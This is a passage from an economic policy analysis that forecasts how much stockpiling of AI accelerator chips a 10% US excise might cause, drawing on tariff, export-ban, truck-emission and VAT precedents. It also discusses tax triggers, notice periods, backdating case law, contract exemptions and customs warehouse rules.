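The argument for the boom is much stronger over a longer period. Stockpiling only moves purchases earlier, so imports should eventually fall. Instead, American imports of computer hardware and semiconductors exceeded $450 billion in 2025, and rose 60% in the year after Trump's inauguration, according to Tom's Hardware. Total goods imports from Taiwan were about $12.5 billion in March 2025 and $16.2 billion that May. In July 2026 they reached a record $25.7 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *July 2026 Press Highlights* (2026). Stockpiling alone can't explain why imports from Taiwan doubled over sixteen months.

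The AI boom thus accounts for most of the lasting rise in server imports. Tariff avoidance probably affected the timing of some deliveries in early 2025, but the published data don't show exactly how many.

### Comparing the rush with the three forecasts

The semiconductor figures can at least give a range. Imports in that category came to $80.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, and the size of the rush depends on what they would have been without the tariffs:

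- If they had followed the trend fitted to 2022–2024, they would have been $55.2 billion, so the rush was worth $25.4 billion.
- If they had stayed at the level of the previous quarter, they would have been $71.0 billion, which makes the rush $9.7 billion.
- If they had kept growing by 12% a quarter, as they had on average over the previous two quarters, they would have been about $79.5 billion. The rush then shrinks to little more than $1 billion.

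The trend is too low a baseline, for the reason already given. Continued growth is probably too high a baseline, because imports averaged 17% less in April and May than in the first quarter, and some of that drop looks like the aftermath of early buying. The previous quarter is a rough compromise. It might be slightly too high if importers started rushing after the November election, but there is little sign of that, since semiconductor imports were lower in November and December than in October.

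The $9.7 billion equals about 7% of six months' imports at the late-2024 rate. The same calculation for Taiwanese machinery gives an increase of $3.8 billion, or 8%. The example tax also gives six months' notice, and its low and middle forecasts allow for extra deliveries of 2% and 10%. The 2025 increases fall between those two forecasts, though some of each increase must have been ordinary growth.

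This agreement supports the forecast, but not strongly. Neither category separates accelerators from other goods, and importers in 2025 were responding to an uncertain tariff that might have been far higher than 10%. They also had less than six months between the inauguration and 2 April. A clear start date and a longer warning could lead to more early deliveries, while the tighter supply in 2026 would limit them.

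These numbers don't test the high forecast, in which sellers can fill every early order. Medicines come closest, with March imports at more than twice their late-2024 average. They show how large a rush can become when producers have stock to ship and buyers can store it cheaply. If accelerators were plentiful in 2028, a forecaster could not assume that the response would be as mild as it was in 2025.

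### The chip duty of January 2026

The 25% duty that the United States imposed on AI chips themselves on 14 January 2026 should have been a cleaner test. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that it applies only to logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, under three customs subheadings for data-processing machines and their parts. Seven exceptions cover repairs, research, start-ups, public-sector use, consumer electronics, civil industrial uses and data centres.

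The data-centre exception matters most. Hsiao reports that the US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, and that importers paid hardly any duty on them. A 25% duty on all of those imports would have come to about $36 billion. The American Action Forum estimated that a 25% semiconductor tariff with many exemptions could raise costs by only $4 billion.

The exception applies only to data centres above 100 megawatts, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry lobby that wants it extended to every site. Hyperscalers building large campuses therefore had no reason to rush imports before January. Smaller operators that met none of the other exceptions did have a reason, but their share of the market is too small to show up clearly in national trade figures.

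Those figures show no obvious rush. Total imports fell by $2.6 billion in January, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, January 2026* (2026), but that total covers all goods and services. February is more useful, because firms that had stocked up on computers before the duty should have imported fewer afterwards. Instead, goods imports rose by $14.0 billion that month, and S&P Global's *Picture this* (2026) found that computers, computer accessories and semiconductors led the increase. With data centres exempt, we would expect roughly this pattern whether or not buyers respond to taxes.

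### The threat to end the data-centre exemption

Buyers had a better reason to hurry later in the year. The Commerce Department was due to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July, and its findings could have ended the exemption. Stan noted that the department had published nothing by 27 August. By then the press was reporting plans for a second, broader phase of the duty. Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* said this phase might cover data-centre servers, laptops and game consoles, with relief for companies that invest in American chipmaking. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that a broad semiconductor tariff was coming and would exempt firms committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

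This threat gave a large data-centre owner a stronger reason to buy early than the example tax does. If the owner thought a 25% duty had an even chance of taking effect, and storing chips cost 35% of their price a year, the break-even wait would be 4.3 months, compared with 3.4 months for the example tax. Buying early should have been worthwhile for any buyer who could find the chips.

Imports of computers, accessories and semiconductors did jump in July 2026, rising by a combined $14 billion from June, according to The Washington Times (2026). Imports of all goods and services rose by 2.8%, or about $11 billion, to $399.3 billion (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026*, 2026), so imports of everything else must have fallen slightly.

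July's jump could be early buying by firms that expected the exemption to end. It could equally come from new data centres, a new generation of servers or the uneven timing of large deliveries. If buyers had treated 1 July as the deadline, they would have bought more in May and June and less in July. But the deadline passed without a decision, so they may have kept buying early. Only a clear slump in later months would favour early buying as the explanation, and chips are so scarce that imports might not slump even if firms had bought early.

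The number of accelerators imported also can't be worked out from the unit counts or values in the customs data, because a modern AI server can hold far more computing power than the machine it replaces. In figures that CCIA uses to argue against a tariff, the number of digital processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. In 2026, up to August, the number fell another 24% from a year earlier while value more than doubled.

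Nobody appears to have published a measurement of early chip buying in 2026. Measuring it would require data on monthly accelerator deliveries by model and on how many accelerators buyers were holding uninstalled. Nvidia and its largest customers have most of that data.

By late October the exemption was still under review. A separate proposal then seemed to reduce the danger for chip buyers. On 25 November the US Trade Representative published draft tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 on countries it accuses of manufacturing overcapacity. The draft for Taiwan would set a 15% rate, or up to 25% in an alternative version. It leaves out servers, processors and other integrated circuits but would tax most power supplies and cooling fans shipped separately, according to *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026). Written comments are due by 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January.

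The draft does not remove the threat of a second chip duty. 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로* explains that semiconductors are left out of the draft because they already come under Section 232, the law the government would use for the second phase. As of early December 2026, the January duty and its data-centre exemption appear to remain in force, and buyers still have no date for any change.

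### What carries over from a tariff to an excise

An excise should produce a rush with similar timing to the one in 2025, because buyers would also crowd their purchases into the last weeks before the tax starts. Sellers' inventories should also play a similar role.

The example tax would probably raise the price of accelerators for delivery in June, as a planned tariff raised the price of copper in 2025. When Trump announced on 8 July that a 50% copper tariff would start on 1 August, the price rose to a record, Tuccille reports. Three weeks left little time to ship more metal, so the copper that could arrive before the deadline became more valuable.

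A company can avoid a tariff by importing its own goods before the start date, even if it hasn't sold them. Drug companies did this in 2025, partly to record more of their profit in low-tax countries such as Ireland. If an excise applies to the first sale, a chipmaker that moves stock into an American warehouse gains nothing unless it also finds a buyer before the tax starts. If the excise applies to imports instead, moving stock early works, unless the rules for warehouses and free-trade zones prevent it.

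The 2025 tariffs taxed Chinese goods much more heavily than Vietnamese ones, so importers could save money by changing suppliers, and the estimates of avoided duty include those savings. The example excise is the same wherever the chip was made, so importers can't reduce it by switching countries. A forecast should therefore leave out supplier switching, which is another reason not to apply the 13% or 19% to chips.

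The legal basis of a tax also affects how much buyers stockpile before it starts. Trump imposed most of the 2025 tariffs by emergency decree and changed them repeatedly. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not permit them, and the government may have to refund importers up to $175 billion, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates $175 billion in government refunds* (2026). An importer who expected a refund had less to gain from buying early. An excise passed by a legislature would be harder to overturn, so buyers would take its start date more seriously, and a 10% excise could cause more early buying than a 10% tariff that might be changed or struck down.

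The largest difference is that the January 2026 duty exempted data centres, and so the biggest buyers of AI chips, while the example tax would apply to them from the first day. So far, no American chip tax has given those buyers a firm deadline for stocking up before it applied to them.

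## Checking the forecast against purchases ahead of other taxes and bans

In early 2025, Chinese firms rushed to order Nvidia's H20, an AI chip made for their market, because they expected the US government to ban its export. They were anticipating a ban rather than a tax, so the best evidence on price rises closer to 10% comes from purchases by American truck operators and by households in Europe and Japan.

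### Orders and deliveries of the H20

Nvidia began selling the H20 in China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it now needed a licence to export the chip, and sales stopped.

Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured Nvidia H20 shipments worth billions* (2025), citing Nikkei Asia, puts the figure for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance at $12 billion, or one million chips. The three firms wanted a year's supply, according to GuruFocus' *Chinese Tech Giants Spent Billions on Nvidia Chips*.

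Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (2025) concludes that purchases quadrupled, but it compares the $16 billion of orders with sales, using Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong, which had averaged about $4.3 billion a quarter over the previous year. For the quarter to 27 April, NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the licence rule and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship because of the rule. Without the rule, Nvidia would have delivered $7.1 billion of H20s that quarter, less than half of the orders. It also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, according to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025). The two quarters total $15.1 billion, so Nvidia would have needed about six months to fill the orders.

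The H20 case therefore supports the forecast's assumption that deliveries limit a rush more than orders do, but it gives less support to the middle forecast's 10% limit on extra deliveries. The planned $7.1 billion of H20s was two thirds more than Nvidia's average quarterly revenue from all its products in China. Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* says the chip had no market outside China, so Nvidia could not have reached that figure by diverting H20s from other countries.

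Some of the increase was unrelated to the ban. Demand for the cheap AI models of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek was booming, and Reuters attributed a surge in H20 orders in February to this demand, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. However, a Chinese technology executive quoted in KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* said the whole industry had expected the export curb. Both motives probably contributed, but the sales figures can't show how much of the increase came from each.

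Nvidia could also increase deliveries to China by a large percentage without using much of its total output, since H20s brought in only about a tenth of its $44.1 billion revenue that quarter. A country that buys a tenth of the world's accelerators might get a similar increase in deliveries before a tax, but the United States probably could not, because it already buys so many.

### Why a ban causes a bigger rush than a tax

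A firm that buys after the example tax starts pays $4,000 more for its chip, while a firm that misses a ban can't buy the chip at all and has to use a worse one, rent computing power abroad or do without. In the break-even formula, this loss replaces the tax rate. If storing a chip costs 35% of its price a year, buying it a year early makes sense only if missing out would cost at least 35% of the price. Firms that wanted a year's supply of H20s presumably expected to lose at least that much, whereas a 10% tax justifies buying at most 3.4 months early. A ban also makes storage cheaper, because chips already in the country lose value more slowly when nobody can import better ones.

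The lack of a date made Chinese buyers hurry too. Waiting another month to buy a chip that isn't needed yet saves about 2.9% of its price in carrying costs. If missing out would cost as much as the chip, a 3% chance of a ban during that month is enough to justify buying now. For a 10% tax, the chance of it starting that month would have to be 29%. Buyers who fear a ban therefore keep buying for months. Some of the H20 orders dated from 2024, according to Wccftech's *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion Of NVIDIA’s H20*.

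Sellers also have more to lose from a ban than from a tax. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and for supplies it had agreed to buy. A chipmaker with unsold accelerators on 1 July could still sell them, though it might have to absorb some of the tax.

Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, ahead of expected American export curbs. *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (2024), a Reuters story in Qatar Tribune, says that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more of it from Samsung since early that year. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. According to Asia Times, most of the firms wanted HBM2E, a type two generations behind the best. The 30% figure doesn't show how much of the buying was stockpiling, because there is no earlier share to compare it with and Chinese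 demand was growing anyway. Stockpiling memory wouldn't help anyone avoid the example tax, which would apply to the finished accelerator whatever the age of its parts.

Neither case can show how far a rush reduces later sales, because a ban cuts sales whether or not anyone bought early. A year after the licence rule, NVIDIA was still assuming no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the coming quarter.

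### Heavy trucks before the 2007 emission standards

American truck operators had about six years' warning of a price rise close in size to the example tax. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed a rule that cut the soot allowed from new diesel engines by 90%, starting in 2007. The head of the truck maker Navistar said the new heavy trucks cost $7,000 to $10,000 more than the previous year's (Transport Topics, *Navistar Says ’07s More Fuel Efficient*, 2007). That is a rise of 7% to 10% on a $100,000 truck.

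Trucks are like accelerators in that companies buy both to earn money, use them for years and can choose when to replace them. Operators could also keep buying trucks after the deadline, at a higher price.

*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) predicts monthly American sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015, using economic output, the oil price, the year and the time of year, and compares actual sales with the prediction around the deadline. Operators bought about 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks a month than predicted in the seven months before the deadline, and about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer in the seven months after. The rush came to about 30,000 trucks, or roughly two months' sales at the average of 14,367 a month. The rise and the fall did not differ significantly in size, which suggests that operators moved purchases rather than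 cancelling them.

The study has a problem with its dates, however. It puts the start of the rule in July 2007, so its seven months of early buying run from December 2006 to June 2007. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking (2007) gives the date as 1 January 2007 and reports that sales that May were 51% lower than a year earlier, so May is unlikely to have been part of the rush. The model compares each month with the average for its calendar year. If sales fell throughout 2007, the early months would look unusually high and the later ones unusually low, which may account for some of the rush that the study measured.

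Other estimates don't depend on the July date. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reports that industry analysts estimated that about 55,000 trucks were bought early. North American factories built 378,000 of the heaviest trucks in 2006. If that total includes the 55,000, the early purchases equal about two months of the remaining production. The consultancy NERA's estimate was larger, at 104,077 extra trucks in 2005 and 2006 and a shortfall of 149,272 in 2007 and 2008, according to the dealers' association NADA. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins criticise NERA's work for not allowing for changes in the economy and the oil price. The recession could explain why the shortfall was larger than the number of extra trucks.

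ERM (2022) compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks around four sets of engine standards, including those of 2007, and found too little evidence to conclude that buyers had rushed to purchase early. Kenny Vieth of the forecasting firm ACT Research called this conclusion nonsense in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022). Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered comparing trucks with cars but decided against it, because the economy and fuel prices affect car and truck sales differently. Their objection is good, and the record sales of 2006 followed by the collapse of 2007 make some early buying likely.

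Lam and Bausell (2007) studied an earlier deadline, in 2002, when the EPA brought forward standards planned for 2004. They found that truck production in the United States and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before the deadline, adding a little over one month's output. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no comparable effect in 2002. They suggest that the 2007 rush was stronger because that year's standards cost more to meet and relied on technology that many operators didn't know.

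Buyers in 2006 also worried about breakdowns, maintenance and fuel economy. A tax raises a chip's price without making it less reliable, so the 2007 rush probably overstates how buyers would respond to a 10% excise tax.

### The truck factories that sold out in 2026

Truck operators faced another deadline in 2026, ahead of tighter engine standards for 2027. Trucks, Parts, Service's *Annual truck order season concludes in August as EPA pre-buy ends* (2026) puts the extra cost of a fully compliant engine at $8,000 to $12,000. Orders in the first seven months of the year were 120% higher than a year earlier, according to CCJ's *EPA rules, sold-out build slots slow surging Class 8 truck orders*. But FleetOwner's *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* reports that manufacturers reached their production limit in the summer. The rush ended months before the deadline because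 no 2026 trucks were left to order.

The deadline was only one reason for the increase. ACT Research told Transport Topics (2026) that a freight recovery was supporting demand. Fleet Maintenance's *As EPA27 approaches, fleets still fighting through regulatory fog* describes the early buying as subdued because operators were unsure what the final rules would be. Accelerator buyers would probably face the same production limit.

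### Household appliances before rises in VAT

A rise in VAT changes only a product's price, which makes the effect of the tax easier to isolate. *Unit Sales and Price Effects of Pre-announced Consumption Tax Reforms* (Buettner and Madzharova, 2020) covers 33 changes in the standard VAT rate in the European Union between 2004 and 2013, using data on about 72,000 models of washing machines, refrigerators and other large appliances in 22 countries. It compares sales of each model in a country that changed its rate with sales of the same model elsewhere in the EU.

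For each percentage point added to the tax, sales rose by about 2.5% in the last month before the change. They then dropped sharply and stayed about 2% below their original level, which suggests that some households stopped buying or replaced their appliances less often. This 2% applies to tax rises that governments made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. For all 33 changes, the lasting drop was nearly 4%, but many of these came during a slump that could itself have reduced sales.

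Two other results matter for the example tax. In the two months before the tax rose, shops raised prices by about a third of the increase, so buying early saved less than the full increase. Longer notice made little difference. When governments announced the change more than three months ahead, sales in the last month rose by 2.2% per point, close to the average for all changes.

Japan raised its consumption tax, a form of VAT, from 3% to 5% on 1 April 1997. Parliament had passed the increase in June 1996, but the opposition promised to postpone it, and the public could be sure of the increase only from late December. *The Household Expenditure Response to a Consumption Tax Rate Increase* (Cashin, 2017) used monthly spending records from about 129,000 households. In February, their spending on durable goods was 8% higher than it would otherwise have been, and in March it was 23% higher. It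 was 13% lower in April and returned to normal within a few months.

The response varied by product roughly as the break-even formula predicts. Households brought forward purchases of furniture and appliances more than purchases of consumer electronics, which lose value faster. Car sales hardly changed, perhaps because replacing a car is expensive and a lot of trouble.

Cashin and Unayama (2016), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, found that the average Japanese household spent ¥30,231 more in the quarter before the tax rise than it would have otherwise. They found no lasting fall in real spending after allowing for purchases that households had shifted in time, so households gave up few or no purchases because of the tax.

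The European and Japanese studies reach different conclusions about lost purchases. Japan had cut income taxes to offset its tax increase, so households could afford as much as before, whereas many European governments raised VAT to reduce deficits. This contrast may explain part of the difference, though Buettner and Madzharova found little sign that changes in household income affected their results.

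### Which case is closest to the example tax

The table shows how the cases compare. "Cost of missing the deadline" is the rise in the buyer's price, except for the two bans.

| Case | Cost of missing the deadline | Notice | Size of the rush | How much later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 2024 | No later supply | Expected, but no date | Unknown; China was about 30% of Samsung's sales | Can't be measured |
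| Nvidia H20, 2025 | No later supply | Expected, but no date | At least $16 billion ordered; $4.6 billion delivered | Can't be measured |
| US heavy trucks, 2007 | 7–10% | About 6 years | About two months' sales | Roughly all, over about seven months |
| European VAT, 2004–2013 | About 0.8% per point of VAT | 3 days to 18 months; median just over 3 months | 2.5% of a month's sales per point | More than all; sales stayed 2% lower per point |
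| Japanese consumption tax, 1997 | 1.9% | 9 months from the law; 3 months of certainty | 31% of a month's spending on durables | All, within a few months |

The 2007 truck rush is the best guide to how many chips buyers would want to buy early, because the price rise was about the size the tax would cause, the buyers were businesses, and they could still buy after the deadline. The H20 is a better guide to what happens when a seller can't keep up with orders, but its buyers feared losing supply, so its order figures are far too high to use for a tax.

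The household studies provide a rough check once their price rises are put on the same scale. If purchases responded in proportion to the price rise, a 10% rise would bring forward 1.6 months of purchases based on the Japanese response, but only about 0.3 months based on the European one. The European figure extrapolates well beyond the tax changes in that study, none of which exceeded five percentage points.

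All these figures are below the 3.4 months that the break-even formula gives for accelerators. The formula assumes that every buyer knows what it will need and acts on even the smallest saving. Real buyers are less certain of their needs and may not have the money or staff to buy everything early. Chips also lose value faster than trucks, which is another reason to expect no more than the truck operators' two months.

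### Adjusting the three forecasts

Two months of purchases come to 200,000 chips, so the high forecast falls from 343,000 to 200,000.

A smaller rush would not change the low and middle forecasts, because buyers would still want far more chips than sellers could deliver. But the evidence on deliveries justifies a wider middle forecast. The 2025 tariff rush was consistent with extra deliveries of up to about 8%, but truck makers raised production by more than 20% before the 2002 deadline, and Nvidia planned an even larger increase for China. Chip production is harder to expand than truck production, so 20% is a reasonable upper limit for a country that buys a small share of the world's accelerators. A figure of 10% remains more plausible for the United States.

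| Forecast | Chips brought forward, original | Chips brought forward, adjusted | First-year tax lost, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,000 | 12,000 | $48 million (1%) |
| Middle | 60,000 | 60,000–120,000 | $240–480 million (5–10%) |
| High | 343,000 | 200,000 | $800 million (17%) |

The truck case also suggests a longer slump than the break-even formula does. If the slump offset 200,000 early purchases over seven months, sales would run about 29,000 a month below normal until the end of January. A treasury could mistake weak sales in November for cancelled purchases when buyers were still drawing on chips they had bought early.

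The household studies give a wide range for cancelled purchases. Scaled to the price rise, the lasting European drop would mean 24% fewer sales, or 288,000 of the 1.2 million chips planned for the first year, which is more than the whole rush in the high forecast. The Japanese result would mean no lost sales. While chips are sold out, the loss should be close to zero, because another customer would take any chip that a buyer gave up. In a glut, no other customer would be waiting, and cancelled purchases could cost the treasury more than stockpiling.

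## Choosing the start date and the rules for orders already placed

The forecasts so far are for a tax on every chip delivered from 1 July, including chips ordered earlier. Taxing chips at some point other than delivery, giving less notice or exempting old orders would change how many chips avoid the tax, in some cases by far more than stockpiling does.

### Which event makes the tax due

An AI chip can take many months to leave the factory, clear customs, be sold, reach a data centre and start running. The law has to name one of these events as the trigger for the tax. A firm avoids the example tax only if that event happens by 30 June.

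| Trigger | What must happen by 30 June | Easiest way to beat the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the factory | The maker ships the chip from its plant | Move finished chips to the maker's own warehouse |
| Customs entry | The importer clears the chip through customs | Import chips before finding a buyer |
| Sale | Buyer and seller complete the sale | Sign now and deliver later |
| Delivery | The chip reaches the buyer | Store it in the buyer's warehouse |
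| Installation | The operator puts the chip to work | Plug it in briefly, or report a false date |

Taxing chips at the factory gate keeps the number of taxpayers small. Britain does roughly this with cigarettes, where duty is payable on "removal for home use", according to the British tax authority's information sheet *Anti-forestalling restrictions on removals of cigarettes*. But many accelerators are made in Taiwan, where another country's excise doesn't apply. For those chips, the nearest equivalent is a tax at customs entry.

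Customs officers already record the date and value of each shipment. A tax triggered at customs would also cover the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which might never change owners inside the country. But a chipmaker could bring in unsold stock before the deadline, as drug companies did in 2025. Imports would then rise in June while deliveries to data centres stayed flat. Chips made domestically would also need a separate trigger.

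A sale is harder to date. It could count from when the contract is signed, when the buyer pays or when ownership transfers, and the parties can arrange all three on paper. Amazon already takes ownership of some server racks before its data centres can use them. If the tax depended on when ownership transferred, any large buyer could do the same, with invoices dated June for chips that stay on the supplier's premises until the autumn.

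If the tax applies to chips delivered after the start date, inspectors can check shipping records, and buyers can avoid the tax only on chips that sellers can produce in time. The law has to define delivery as arrival at the buyer's own site, or sellers could claim to have delivered chips that they had only moved within their own warehouse.

Taxing chips when they are installed would make stockpiling pointless. The firm that bought a chip in May for a building due to open in September would owe its $4,000 in September. But only the operator knows for certain when a chip went into use. The tax office would need a record of each serial number, or it might tax the same chip twice if the owner moved it to another building. It could look for false dates by comparing the chips an operator reports with its site's electricity use. The rule would also penalise firms whose power connection came late,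 even if they had bought their chips long before anyone proposed a tax.

Delivery therefore suits the example tax best. For imported chips, the drafter could make the tax due at customs entry or at delivery to the firm that will use them, whichever comes later. A chipmaker would then gain nothing by filling an American warehouse with unsold stock.

### How much notice to give

President Trump signed the January 2026 chip duty on 14 January, and it took effect at 12:01 a.m. the next day, under the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Buyers who learned of the duty from the announcement had no time to import chips before it applied.

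However, a surprise start prevents stockpiling only if buyers don't expect it, and many had heard threats of a chip tariff for months. If buyers see a 30% chance that the example tax will start next month, the break-even formula gives a wait of about one month, compared with 3.4 months if they are certain. A jump in deliveries just before the announcement would suggest that buyers had expected the tax.

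A president can impose some tariffs overnight because Congress has already delegated that power. A new excise would need an act of Congress, and the bill would normally be public for weeks or months before it became law.

Once the law has passed, sellers need time to register, change their invoices and learn how to file returns. At 100,000 chips a month, each month of waiting loses $400 million in tax on chips that buyers would have bought anyway. A six-month wait would lose $2.4 billion, ten times the middle forecast of $240 million lost to stockpiling in the United States. Cutting the wait from six months to one would recover $2 billion of that, even if nobody changed their buying plans.

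Stockpiling is a weaker reason for short notice, since longer warning hardly changed the rush to buy before the European VAT rises. Chip sellers might respond more to the length of notice than shops did, because they need time to find extra chips. If the government gives too little notice, it will find out from late returns and invoices that leave out the tax.

### Taxing deliveries made before the law passed

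A legislature can also backdate the tax. Suppose a bill introduced on 1 January taxes all deliveries from that day, even if it passes months later. Buying a chip in May instead of September then saves no tax, so buyers who expect the backdating to survive in court lose their reason to rush.

American courts usually let Congress backdate changes to existing taxes. In the leading case, Congress had created an estate-tax deduction in 1986 for selling shares to a company's employee stock ownership plan, but had mistakenly not required the dead person to have owned the shares. Jerry Carlton, the executor of an estate, bought 1.5 million shares in MCI that December and sold them to the company's employee plan two days later. He lost $631,000 on the shares but cut the estate's tax by about $2.5 million. A year later Congress removed the deduction for such deals, backdating the change to October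 1986.

The Supreme Court upheld the change in *United States v. Carlton* (1994), although Carlton had read the original law correctly and relied on it. The Court found that Congress had a legitimate purpose, because the mistake could have cost $7 billion instead of the expected $300 million. It also found that Congress had acted promptly and reached back only slightly more than a year.

A chip excise would be a new tax, and an older case is less favourable to backdating new taxes. Isaac Untermyer made a gift on 23 May 1924, ten days before the president signed the country's first gift tax, which covered the whole calendar year. In *Untermyer v. Anderson* (1928), the Supreme Court held that the government could not tax his gift, because a taxpayer "ought not to be required to guess the outcome of pending measures".

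Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that a legislature should be able to backdate a tax far enough to stop people avoiding it while the bill was pending. He pointed out that England had long backdated customs and excise duties, in some cases to the day the House of Commons agreed to them. Someone drafting a chip tax would want to use the same argument.

In *Carlton* the Court did not overrule *Untermyer*, but said it came from an era of stricter review that the Court had since abandoned and was essentially limited to a "wholly new tax". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that Congress still could not impose a wholly new tax retroactively. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Federal Tax Legislation and Due Process* (2026) concludes that challenges to new taxes may still be viable. It also describes a 2022 appeals court ruling that upheld a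 one-time tax on foreign earnings going back 30 years. The Supreme Court later reviewed that case but didn't rule on the backdating.

A chip excise backdated by six months might survive in court, but a treasury could not safely spend the money until the courts ruled. Doubt about the ruling would also bring back some of the rush to buy early. If buyers thought the backdating had an even chance of failing, they could still gain by buying up to 1.7 months early. Backdating a later rate increase would be much safer, because it would change a tax that already existed.

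Backdating the tax would also leave sellers owing money they had never collected. A seller that delivered a chip in March for $40,000, for example, would owe $4,000. Careful sellers would start adding a clause in January that made the buyer pay the tax if the bill passed, and disputes over older contracts would end up in court.

### Orders signed before the announcement

Some firms will have signed contracts before anyone mentioned a tax. They couldn't have allowed for it in the price, which is the main argument for exempting them. But an exemption written for a few buyers can end up covering most of the market.

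The United States wrote a fairly tight exemption in June 2024, when it extended a tariff to two-sided solar panels. The White House's *Proclamation 10779* (2024) spared panels that importers brought in under existing contracts, on several conditions:

- The parties had signed the contract before 17 May, five weeks before the proclamation.
- The contract already provided for import or delivery within 90 days of the tariff's start.
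- The parties had not changed the delivery date on or after 17 May.
- The panels actually entered the country within the 90 days.

US Customs and Border Protection set the window at 26 June to 23 September. Importers had to upload a certificate with each customs entry, and the agency could also ask to see the contract. Because of the early cut-off, no firm could read the proclamation and then sign a contract to qualify. The ban on new delivery dates stopped firms from moving an order due much later into the window.

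The 90-day limit would matter most for AI chips. Without it, a hyperscaler with a three-year agreement for 300,000 accelerators would avoid $1.2 billion of tax, while a start-up that buys a few chips at a time would pay from the first day. The exemption would then add to the advantage the largest buyers already have from owning untaxed chips.

Some supply agreements fix a price or a place in the queue but leave the quantity open, so an exemption should cover only the chips that the buyer must pay for even if it cancels. It should also lapse if the buyer transfers the contract, since an exempt order would be worth up to $4,000 a chip to a firm without one. If the rules were too loose, contract dates would cluster just before the cut-off, and the exempt share of deliveries would stay high instead of shrinking.

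A drafter can protect sellers without an exemption by giving them a legal right to add the tax to a price already agreed. The buyer with the March order for August delivery would then pay $44,000. This is hard on a buyer with a fixed budget, but the treasury loses no revenue, and old and new customers both pay the tax.

### Chips in transit, in customs warehouses and in free-trade zones

On 1 July some chips will be in transit by air, or by sea if they are already inside servers. The January 2026 duty applied to any covered chip that an importer entered through customs on or after 15 January, even if the chip had left Taiwan before the president signed the measure.

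Exempting goods already in transit would cost little tax revenue if journeys were short. Five days of deliveries to the example country amount to about 17,000 chips, or $67 million of tax. The exemption would need a final arrival date as well as proof of loading, because an importer could otherwise load months of stock in June and send it by the slowest route. A long sea voyage would be a clear warning sign, since these goods normally travel by air.

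Bonded warehouses store imports under customs control until the importer pays the duty. The January duty covered goods "withdrawn from warehouse for consumption" from the start date, so it applied even to chips that had been in bond since December. An excise needs similar wording. If the law taxed chips on arrival in the country instead, importers could fill bonded warehouses in June, before the tax began, and withdraw the chips untaxed in the autumn.

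A free-trade zone is an area inside the country that customs law treats as outside it for the purpose of duties. A firm could bring chips into a zone, build them into a server there and try to pay the duty on servers instead of the duty on chips. The January proclamation dealt with this by requiring "privileged foreign status" for covered chips that entered a zone on or after the start date. This status fixes a chip's customs classification when it enters the zone, so later assembly can't change it. A chip excise should also have a rule for chips already in a zone on 1 July. It should treat switching a chip on inside a zone as an import, because otherwise an operator might avoid the tax by building its data centre there.

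The proclamation also ruled out drawback, a refund of duty on goods that the importer later exports. There would be less reason to refuse refunds under an excise meant to slow the building of domestic data centres, because exported chips would not be used in them.

### Limits on early purchases

A government can restrict how much firms buy before the tax starts, instead of changing the date or the trigger. Britain does this with tobacco. Under the *Tobacco Products Duty Act 1979*, officials who think a duty rise may be coming can declare a "controlled period" of up to three months and limit how much firms release for sale during it. A firm that breaks the limits owes a civil penalty, according to HMRC's *Excise Notice 85c*.

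The date of the tax rise can change after the limits are in place. The 2025 edition of *Excise Notice 85c* first set a controlled period of 80 days from 1 September, assuming a rise on 19 November. HMRC later lengthened the period to 87 days.

An earlier version of the limits had a more serious fault. Manufacturers kept within their quotas but released a large part of their stock in March, just before the Budget, according to *Section 56* (2015), an official note on a law that tightened the limits. A quota for chips would therefore need a separate cap for each month.

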